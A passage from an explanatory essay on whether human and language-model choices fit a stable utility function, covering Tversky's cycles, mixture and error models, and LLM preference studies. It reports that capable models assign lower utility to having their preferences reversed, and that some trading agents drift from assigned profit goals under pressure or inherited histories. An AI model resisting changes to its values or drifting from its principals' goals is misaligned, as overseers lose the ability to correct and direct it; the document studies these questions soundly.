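Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected them to choose the better chance between a and e, where the difference in chances is easy to see. Anyone who did both would have cyclic preferences.

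Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and made each choice 20 times in all. He counted someone as preferring a gamble if they chose it more than half the time.

By this standard, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, always in the direction he predicted. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. One participant accurately described the pattern in an interview afterwards but didn't think it could lead to cycles.

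The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky tested 36 other students once, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the differences in the chances of winning, and eight did when he made the differences between the prizes smaller.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students after a first session, then designed new applicants for each student based on how large a difference in ability that student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples of applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% he would expect if people had transitive preferences but chose inconsistently. The instructions may have encouraged these cycles. Students were told that ability would naturally matter most, but that the scores might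 not be perfectly reliable, which is a good reason to ignore small differences in ability.

### Comparing options attribute by attribute

Tversky explained the cycles with what he called the additive-difference model. A person who adds up scores gives each option a total and then compares the totals. In Tversky's model, the person first compares the options on each attribute and then adds up the advantages and disadvantages. They find $x$ at least as good as $y$ when

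$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big) \geq 0.$$

Here $u_i(x_i)$ is the score of $x$ on attribute $i$, and $\phi_i$ is an increasing function that determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. A disadvantage counts as much as an advantage of the same size, so $\phi_i(-\delta) = -\phi_i(\delta)$.

Suppose that, when a person compares two gambles on the list, the smaller prize subtracts 1.5 points for each step down, and the better chance of winning adds the square of the number of steps. The person chooses a over b because the larger prize is worth 1.5 points and the better chance is worth 1. They choose b over c for the same reason. But they choose c over a, because the two are two steps apart, so the larger prize is worth 3 points and the better chance is worth 4.

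If every $\phi_i$ multiplies the difference by a constant, the model gives the same choices as adding up weighted scores, and a utility function fits. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which the model's preferences are always transitive. With two attributes, the functions can be curved, but they must have the same shape, so that $\phi_1(\delta) = \phi_2(t\delta)$ for some positive $t$. An advantage $\delta_1$ on the first attribute then outweighs a disadvantage $\delta_2$ on the second exactly when $t\delta_1 > \delta_2$, so the choice is still a comparison of weighted scores.

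To see why the same shape isn't enough with three attributes, suppose an agent squares every difference before adding:

| | Safety | Pleasure | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A beats B, because its advantage on safety counts for 9 and its two disadvantages count for 4 each. B beats C by 9 to 8 in the same way. But C beats A, because its advantage on price counts for 16 and its two disadvantages count for 1 each. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no utility function, even though, unlike majority vote, it takes the size of every difference into account.

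Tversky thought that the way people see the options affects whether they judge each option as a whole or compare the options one feature at a time. If political candidates each give a speech about all the issues, voters are more likely to form an overall opinion of each candidate. If the candidates debate one issue at a time, voters are more likely to compare them issue by issue. The same voter could have transitive preferences after the speeches and cyclic ones after the debate.

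### A different ranking each time

A person can choose one option over another more than half the time without having a fixed preference for it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who meets a student at one of three places on campus. Given two of the places, she always chooses the one closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but over many weeks they are cyclic by Tversky's standard, like those of an agent that draws one of its values at random for each choice.

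Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether some mixture of transitive rankings could produce a person's choices. Write $P_{xy}$ for the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. The person must rank $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ at the same time with a probability of at least $P_{xy} + P_{yz} - 1$. Whenever they do, they also rank $x$ above $z$, so

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1.$$

This is called the triangle inequality. With up to five options, a mixture of strict rankings exists if and only if every set of three options satisfies it.

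The first participant in Tversky's experiment chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time. Under the mixture model, the probability of choosing a over e must then be at least 30%, or 6 times in 20. The participant chose a over e 3 times. But 20 choices give only a rough estimate of each probability, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance would produce deviations as large as this participant's about a third of the time. Only one of the eight participants deviated significantly from the model, even though Tversky had selected them because they seemed prone to cycles.

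Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of data from other experiments and found significant deviations in four, about as many as chance would produce. These results are weaker evidence about individuals, because each set combines the choices of many people.

Then they repeated Tversky's first experiment with 18 students they hadn't selected in any way. The students chose between his gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, between gambles that all had the same expected value, and between gambles for prizes such as sandwiches or film rentals. Each student made every choice 20 times, with other choices in between. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two deviated significantly from the mixture model, and both came from the same student.

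The test could have shown that the model was wrong. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated choices from 1,000 randomly selected sets of probabilities that break the triangle inequality, the test detected the violation 77% of the time.

But the mixture model doesn't require a stable utility function. A person who followed a new ranking at every choice could pass the test. The professor does have a stable utility function if we include her location in the domain, because her rule of minimising the distance never changes. For the students, we would need to find some other variable to include, because they sat at the same computer throughout.

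### Mistakes and gradual change

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak, but thinks the triangle inequality is the wrong test. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes a person who makes the same three choices on 100 occasions. On 66 of them they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and on the other 34 they have the reverse cycle. Overall, they choose A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%. Since 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is less than 1, they satisfy the triangle inequality, although their choices form a cycle every time. To detect the cycles, we have to look at the choices a person makes on each occasion instead of the averages.

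The mixture test also assumes that people draw a new ranking for each choice, independently of the earlier ones. Birnbaum checked this with the data from the 18 students. If the draws were independent, the time between two rounds of choices would make no difference to how alike they were, but for 15 of the students, rounds further apart in time were less alike. In another experiment, by Birnbaum and Bahra, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least 40 choices and later followed the opposite ranking perfectly for at least 40.

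The gambles are so close in value that a small change in someone's values could cause such a reversal. Birnbaum gives the example of a person who multiplies each prize by a weight that depends on the chance of winning. A single number, $\gamma$, determines how the weight varies with the chance. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the updated version of gamble e is worth about 7.0 to this person and the updated version of gamble a is worth about 6.5. If $\gamma$ drifts down to 0.4 during the experiment, e is worth about 7.2 and a about 7.7, and the ranking of all five gambles is reversed.

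Birnbaum prefers a model in which people have fixed preferences during each round of choices but sometimes make mistakes, for instance by misreading a gamble or pressing the wrong button. We can estimate how often they make mistakes by offering the same choice twice in a round. If $e$ is the chance of a mistake, the two answers will differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. For example, if they differ 18% of the time, the chance of a mistake is 10%.

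He applied this model to data from 327 people who had chosen between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times larger. In one choice, 181 people picked the safer gamble both times. If the two answers were independent, we would expect only about 143 to do so. The model with mistakes fitted the data for all ten pairs of gambles, and the independence assumption failed for all ten. It failed partly because people differ, since anyone who prefers the safer gamble will tend to pick it both times.

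Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 1% of the participants truly had cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analysed. Of the 183 who changed their answer on at most one of the ten pairs, 77% shared one transitive ranking and 9% had the opposite ranking.

Birnbaum also rejects Tversky's explanation. His evidence comes from the following choices:

| Chance of the higher prize | First gamble | Second gamble | People who prefer the first |
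|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.25, otherwise $3.25 | $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 95% |
| 95% | $4.25, otherwise $3.25 | $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 7% |

The two gambles in each row have the same chance of the higher prize. Someone who compares gambles attribute by attribute would find no difference in the chance, so it would add nothing to the sum, and they would make the same choice in both rows. People instead choose as if the chance of winning multiplies the value of the prize, as in expected utility theory.

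Other researchers still defend the additive-difference model. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a simplified version to individual choices from six repetitions of Tversky's experiment. This version fitted most people's choices very well, including many that were cyclic by Tversky's standard. But the model can also produce transitive preferences, so a good fit doesn't show that a person's preferences are cyclic. *Risky decision making* reports that several recent attempts didn't reproduce Tversky's pattern.

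### Cycles that are harder to explain away

Tversky's gambles may not be the best ones for producing cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. Here is an example of the paradox, in which each lottery pays one of three amounts with equal probability:

| Lottery | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4 or $9 |
| B | $1, $6 or $8 |
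| C | $3, $5 or $7 |

If we draw a prize from each of two lotteries, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences, even though all three pay $5 on average.

Butler and Pogrebna used lotteries designed on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preferences. They also found that people's choices from smaller and larger menus were systematically inconsistent, which is a separate problem for a utility function on the options. Birnbaum has replied that a model with both changing preferences and mistakes could explain the cycles.

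This dispute has lasted so long partly because mistakes needn't be symmetrical. Suppose x is worth 1 more than y to someone, but noise in the comparison lowers that advantage by 2 60% of the time and raises it by 3 40% of the time. The noise averages zero, yet the person chooses y 60% of the time. If this happens with one of the three pairs in a set of three options, a person with transitive preferences can seem to have cyclic ones.

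The time people take to choose provides further evidence, because people generally choose faster and more consistently when they have a stronger preference. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) worked out when the frequency and speed of someone's choices are enough to reveal which of two options they prefer, whatever form the noise takes. They applied this method to two existing experiments on lotteries. Among groups of options where it revealed a preference between each option and the next, and between the last and the first, the preferences formed a genuine cycle in 19% of cases in one experiment and 14% in the other.

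These percentages don't measure how many people have cyclic preferences, because they leave out the groups for which the method gave no answer. The method also relies on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists have found this link in many kinds of tasks, but a person might also choose slowly because a pair of lotteries is hard to read. Still, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the cycles they found, even if the preferences vary from one choice to the next.

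The most frequent cycles involved a series of small changes. For example, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, but then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. Tversky described the reverse pattern, in which people choose the larger prize when the gambles are similar and the better chance when they differ a lot. His explanation that people ignore small differences in probability therefore doesn't fit these cases, even if he was right that people can have cyclic preferences.

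### Which description fits best?

One utility function plus noise seems to best describe how most people choose between simple gambles. In Birnbaum and Gutierrez's data, most of the people who answered consistently shared a single transitive ranking, and a model that allows for mistakes explained why others sometimes changed their answers.

But the function may not be stable. For most of the 18 students, rounds further apart in time were less alike, which suggests that their preferences changed gradually. A mixture of functions can describe this if each function lasts for many choices. It is less plausible that people draw a new ranking for every choice, because choices close together in time would then be no more alike than choices far apart.

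Some people's choices among some sets of options may not fit any function that assigns a value to each option. Response times provide the strongest evidence for this. Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries also suggest that cycles can be common when an experimenter designs the options to produce them. An observer could still predict many of these people's choices by learning how they compare options.

The experiments mostly use options that are close in value, where a small mistake or change of mind can reverse a choice. A utility function could be much more reliable when one option is clearly better. But even perfectly transitive choices between pairs of gambles wouldn't show that a person maximises expected utility, since the people in Allais's experiment could rank all four of his gambles without satisfying independence. Transitive choices also wouldn't show that the same ranking will hold years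 later, because even Tversky's experiment lasted only five weeks.

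## Do language models' choices fit a stable utility function?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, then usually train it further to give answers that people approve of. Nobody writes a utility function into it, so if its choices fit one, the function must have come from training.

Language models are also easier to test than people. Wallis and Friedman expected a child's tastes to change before an experimenter had asked enough questions. A language model normally starts each new conversation in the same state, so researchers can repeat a choice many times without earlier answers affecting later ones.

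Most of the evidence on whether language models' choices fit a stable utility function concerns answers to one form of question. Answers that fit a utility function in that form might change when the questions are reworded. Even if they stayed the same under any wording, they might not predict what the model does when it carries out a task.

### Fitting a function to thousands of answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which one the model would prefer. The model had to reply with one letter. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, to estimate how often the model chose each outcome.

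They then fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean $\mu$ with a variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model will choose $x$ 84% of the time. The outcome with the higher mean is always the more frequent choice, so the formula fits badly if a language model's most frequent choices form many cycles.

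Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to choices from 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, then predicted the choices from other pairs. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted function correctly predicted the more frequent choice 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy also tended to be higher for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

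The largest models also had cyclic preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes less than 1% of the time, whereas coin tosses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. But this is an easier test than Tversky's, because his gambles were close in value. Three random outcomes might be a coffee mug, a New York apartment and an asteroid impact, and a model could rank these correctly even if it compared similar options inconsistently.

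To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87. This result wasn't guaranteed, because the utilities were fitted to how often a model chose each outcome, and a scale fitted that way need not match the one behind its choices among lotteries. A model with a small average error can still violate some of the axioms of expected utility. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly and found widespread violations, though fewer in models that reasoned more before answering.

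The fitted functions may also change with time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another amount up to five years later, and found that GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve. An agent that discounts this way, and measures each delay from the moment of choice, will reverse some of its preferences as the rewards get closer. But the models made all their choices from the same point in time, so the experiment doesn't show whether their preferences would reverse.

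Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processes a description of that outcome. The formula did little better than chance for a small Llama model, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities for a large one. So the large model contains information about how it ranks outcomes, although this doesn't prove that it uses the information to choose.

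### Improving an option

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave newer models a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. A ladder could run from a law that lets people practise their religion only at home to one that protects it everywhere.

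They compared every version on 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passes for a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the percentage of the 3,000 combinations that some of the models passed, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
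| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, so disagreement about which version was better doesn't explain their failures.

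These results may reflect about as much inconsistency as the 92% for GPT-4o, even though they look much worse. Suppose a utility function predicts 92% of a model's choices and its mistakes are independent. It will predict all seven choices on a ladder correctly only $0.92^7$ = 56% of the time. The model would pass slightly more often, because some mistakes leave the order intact. The comparison is rough, since the models and questions differ. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's place on its ladder helped predict choices they had held back.

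A high pass rate can also be misleading, because a model that always chooses the ladder's version, however bad it is, passes without responding to the improvements. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but Opus 4.6 with reasoning was also the configuration that least often showed a statistically significant trend along the ladder. Its choices may well fit a utility function in which most of these outcomes are far apart, but we then learn little from the test about how it ranks outcomes that are close together.

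The results are stronger evidence against the idea that consistency simply increases with size. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. One function could therefore describe a model's choices well on some subjects and poorly on others.

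### Changing the form of the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the fitted utilities depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording, replaced the labels A and B, and put the questions after long software engineering logs. In GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but a correlation over very different outcomes can stay high even if many close choices are reversed.

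Option order had a clearer effect. GPT-4o always answered "A" when asked to choose between a car and $3,000, whichever option came first. It chose the money over the car at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as indifference when the model has to pick a letter. When they average over both orders, the choice counts as 50–50, and the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

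This predicts averages, but not the answer to a single question. To predict that, we could give whichever option comes first a fixed bonus, like the bonus for the pizza that David and John already have. The result is still a utility function, but it now depends partly on an option's position. It is also unclear whether the model is exactly indifferent. If it still always answered "A" when $3,500 replaced $3,000, which it presumably likes less, its preferences would have a gap, as with the sorbet and the two pies.

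Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found larger effects in a study of whether models share the values of particular cultures. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. Either change often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of people's answers across countries.

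In another experiment, the models judged pairs of cover letters for technology jobs. The letters in each pair had the same content but differed in tone, such as how individualistic or collectivist they sounded. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural differences tested. So did telling the model that it was a job applicant or a careers coach instead of a hiring manager. A coach might reasonably judge a letter by different standards, so this change isn't necessarily inconsistent. The changes that came from using a scale with four, five or six points are harder to defend.

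Khan and colleagues also re-examined the most striking claim in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had estimated such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$. A rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between $b_1$ and $b_2$ when $a$ is 1, but only 0.23 when $a$ is 0.1. So if a model's utility rises slowly with the number of lives, even a slight preference for one country implies an extreme exchange rate.

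Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They conclude that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask the question.

A utility function can still fit these answers on both scales if it ranks "no preference" first, "favour country X" second and "favour country Y" third. But this function ranks answers, and it may not reflect how the model values the lives. The forced choices could reveal a slight preference that the model doesn't otherwise express, or they could just show how it breaks ties. To find out, we would need to see how the model allocates something between countries when an equal split is possible.

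### Tests from economics

The studies so far fit a utility function and measure how well it predicts a model's choices. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes starting instead from theorems that give the exact conditions under which some utility function fits a finite set of choices. If a model's choices meet those conditions, no further test of the same data can show that the model is irrational in that sense. Andrews reports no experiments of his own, but suggests measuring how far a model's choices are from meeting the conditions, and using that measure to evaluate models or as a penalty when training them.

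Andrews uses three theorems. The first, de Finetti's, is that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. The penalty for inconsistency is the largest profit per unit staked that a Dutch book can guarantee. It is 0.15 for someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7. The second is Afriat's theorem about shoppers, for which he measures failure with the efficiency index. The index can miss a contradiction when another bundle costs exactly as much as the one bought, but he proves that this almost never happens if the experimenter draws the prices at random.

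The last theorem, by Echenique and Saito, tests beliefs and utilities together. Suppose a model can buy claims that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and claims that pay $1 if it is sunny:

| Price of a rain claim | Price of a sun claim | Budget | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | $5 | 2 rain, 1 sun |
| $1 | $2 | $50 | 10 rain, 20 sun |

The two purchases pass Afriat's test, because the model couldn't have afforded the second purchase on the first occasion. But each time, the model buys more of the claim that costs twice as much. Suppose an extra dollar is never worth more to the model when it has more money. Then this choice makes sense only if the model thinks that claim's outcome is at least twice as likely as the other. The first purchase implies that rain is at least twice as likely as sun, and the second implies the reverse. No fixed beliefs and utility function of this kind fit both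 purchases. Andrews says that nobody appears to have run this test on language models yet.

Researchers have run Afriat's test on language models. Andrews reports that in a study by Chen and colleagues (2023), GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision, higher than people scored in similar experiments. These tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes them easier to pass. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to answer as a particular expert made its choices much less consistent. Andrews therefore recommends testing a model in one role at a time, and also describing the same choice in several ways and counting contradictions between the answers.

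He stresses that a model can pass every test and still have a terrible objective. The theorems guarantee that some utility function exists but put almost no limits on what it ranks highly. A model that consistently spent its whole budget on poison would satisfy Afriat's axiom. Training a model to be consistent could even make it better at pursuing a bad objective, since it would waste less by that objective's standard.

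Training can also change the utility function that fits a model. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions that weren't in the training data.

### From answers to actions

A model's answers could fit a utility function that has little influence on what it does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The small Llama model did so 36.6% of the time, and 30.0% after the training on the assembly's preferences. However, these results only connect two kinds of answer, since the models said what they would do but did not have to act.

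One prediction is that capable systems will protect their values. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, though they note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

Some evidence about actions comes from models that work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal instead of answering one question. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. All the agents drifted further from their assigned goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to pursue a competing one.

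Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Their agents usually had to maximise profit, while news and messages urged them to reduce emissions. No stock served both goals. If $S$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $M$ the money in stocks that serve the other and $T$ the total budget, the drift is

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S - M}{T}.$$

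An agent with $70 in profitable stocks and $30 in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.3.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o mini drifted from its assigned goal, but all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a portfolio and message history from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, although their instructions were still to maximise profit. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

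So the same model with the same instructions can favour profit after one history and low emissions after another. A utility function defined only over instructions and stocks can't fit both choices. One that also included the history would fit both, but as with the bakery, we would need to know which features of the history matter.

Some of this drift does not reflect a change in the model's preferences. GPT-5 mini drifted under vaguer instructions, but not when it was told that it had to reinvest the money already in stocks, so it may have misunderstood the task. Some other models identified the correct goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. An observer who saw only the portfolio might wrongly conclude that these models had started to value both profit and low emissions.

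Menon and colleagues also tested direct conflicts between instructions. The system prompt, which the application's developer writes, told the agent to maximise profit, while a user's message told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always followed the user. Each group could be following a stable rule about whose instructions come first. The choice of stocks would then reflect that rule, not how the model itself weighs profit against emissions.

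### Random and systematic errors

An agent can also fail to reach a goal because its behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence. Suppose we score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and measure squared distance from 1:

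| How often the model is right | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of the time | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row makes the fewest mistakes but has the highest error-incoherence, because hardly any of its error is systematic. High error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean a model is unreliable overall.

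Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question also had higher error-incoherence, with about the same accuracy. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

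This result and Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually makes choices more consistent can both hold, because the studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer attempts with shorter ones when the model was reasoning in both. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence.

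The researchers conclude that capable systems are more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This evidence bears less directly on utility functions, because their measure compares a model's behaviour with a correct answer they chose, not with the model's own preferences. A model could have a stable preference for solving a problem and still make different mistakes each time. If it always makes the same mistake, it may have misunderstood the question despite a preference for the right answer.

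None of these experiments uses a utility function fitted to a model's answers to predict what the same model does over a long task. Researchers could try this with the trading simulation by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes that differ in profit and emissions, then letting it manage a portfolio without telling it which goal to favour. If its investments showed the same trade-off between profit and emissions as its answers, one function would describe both.
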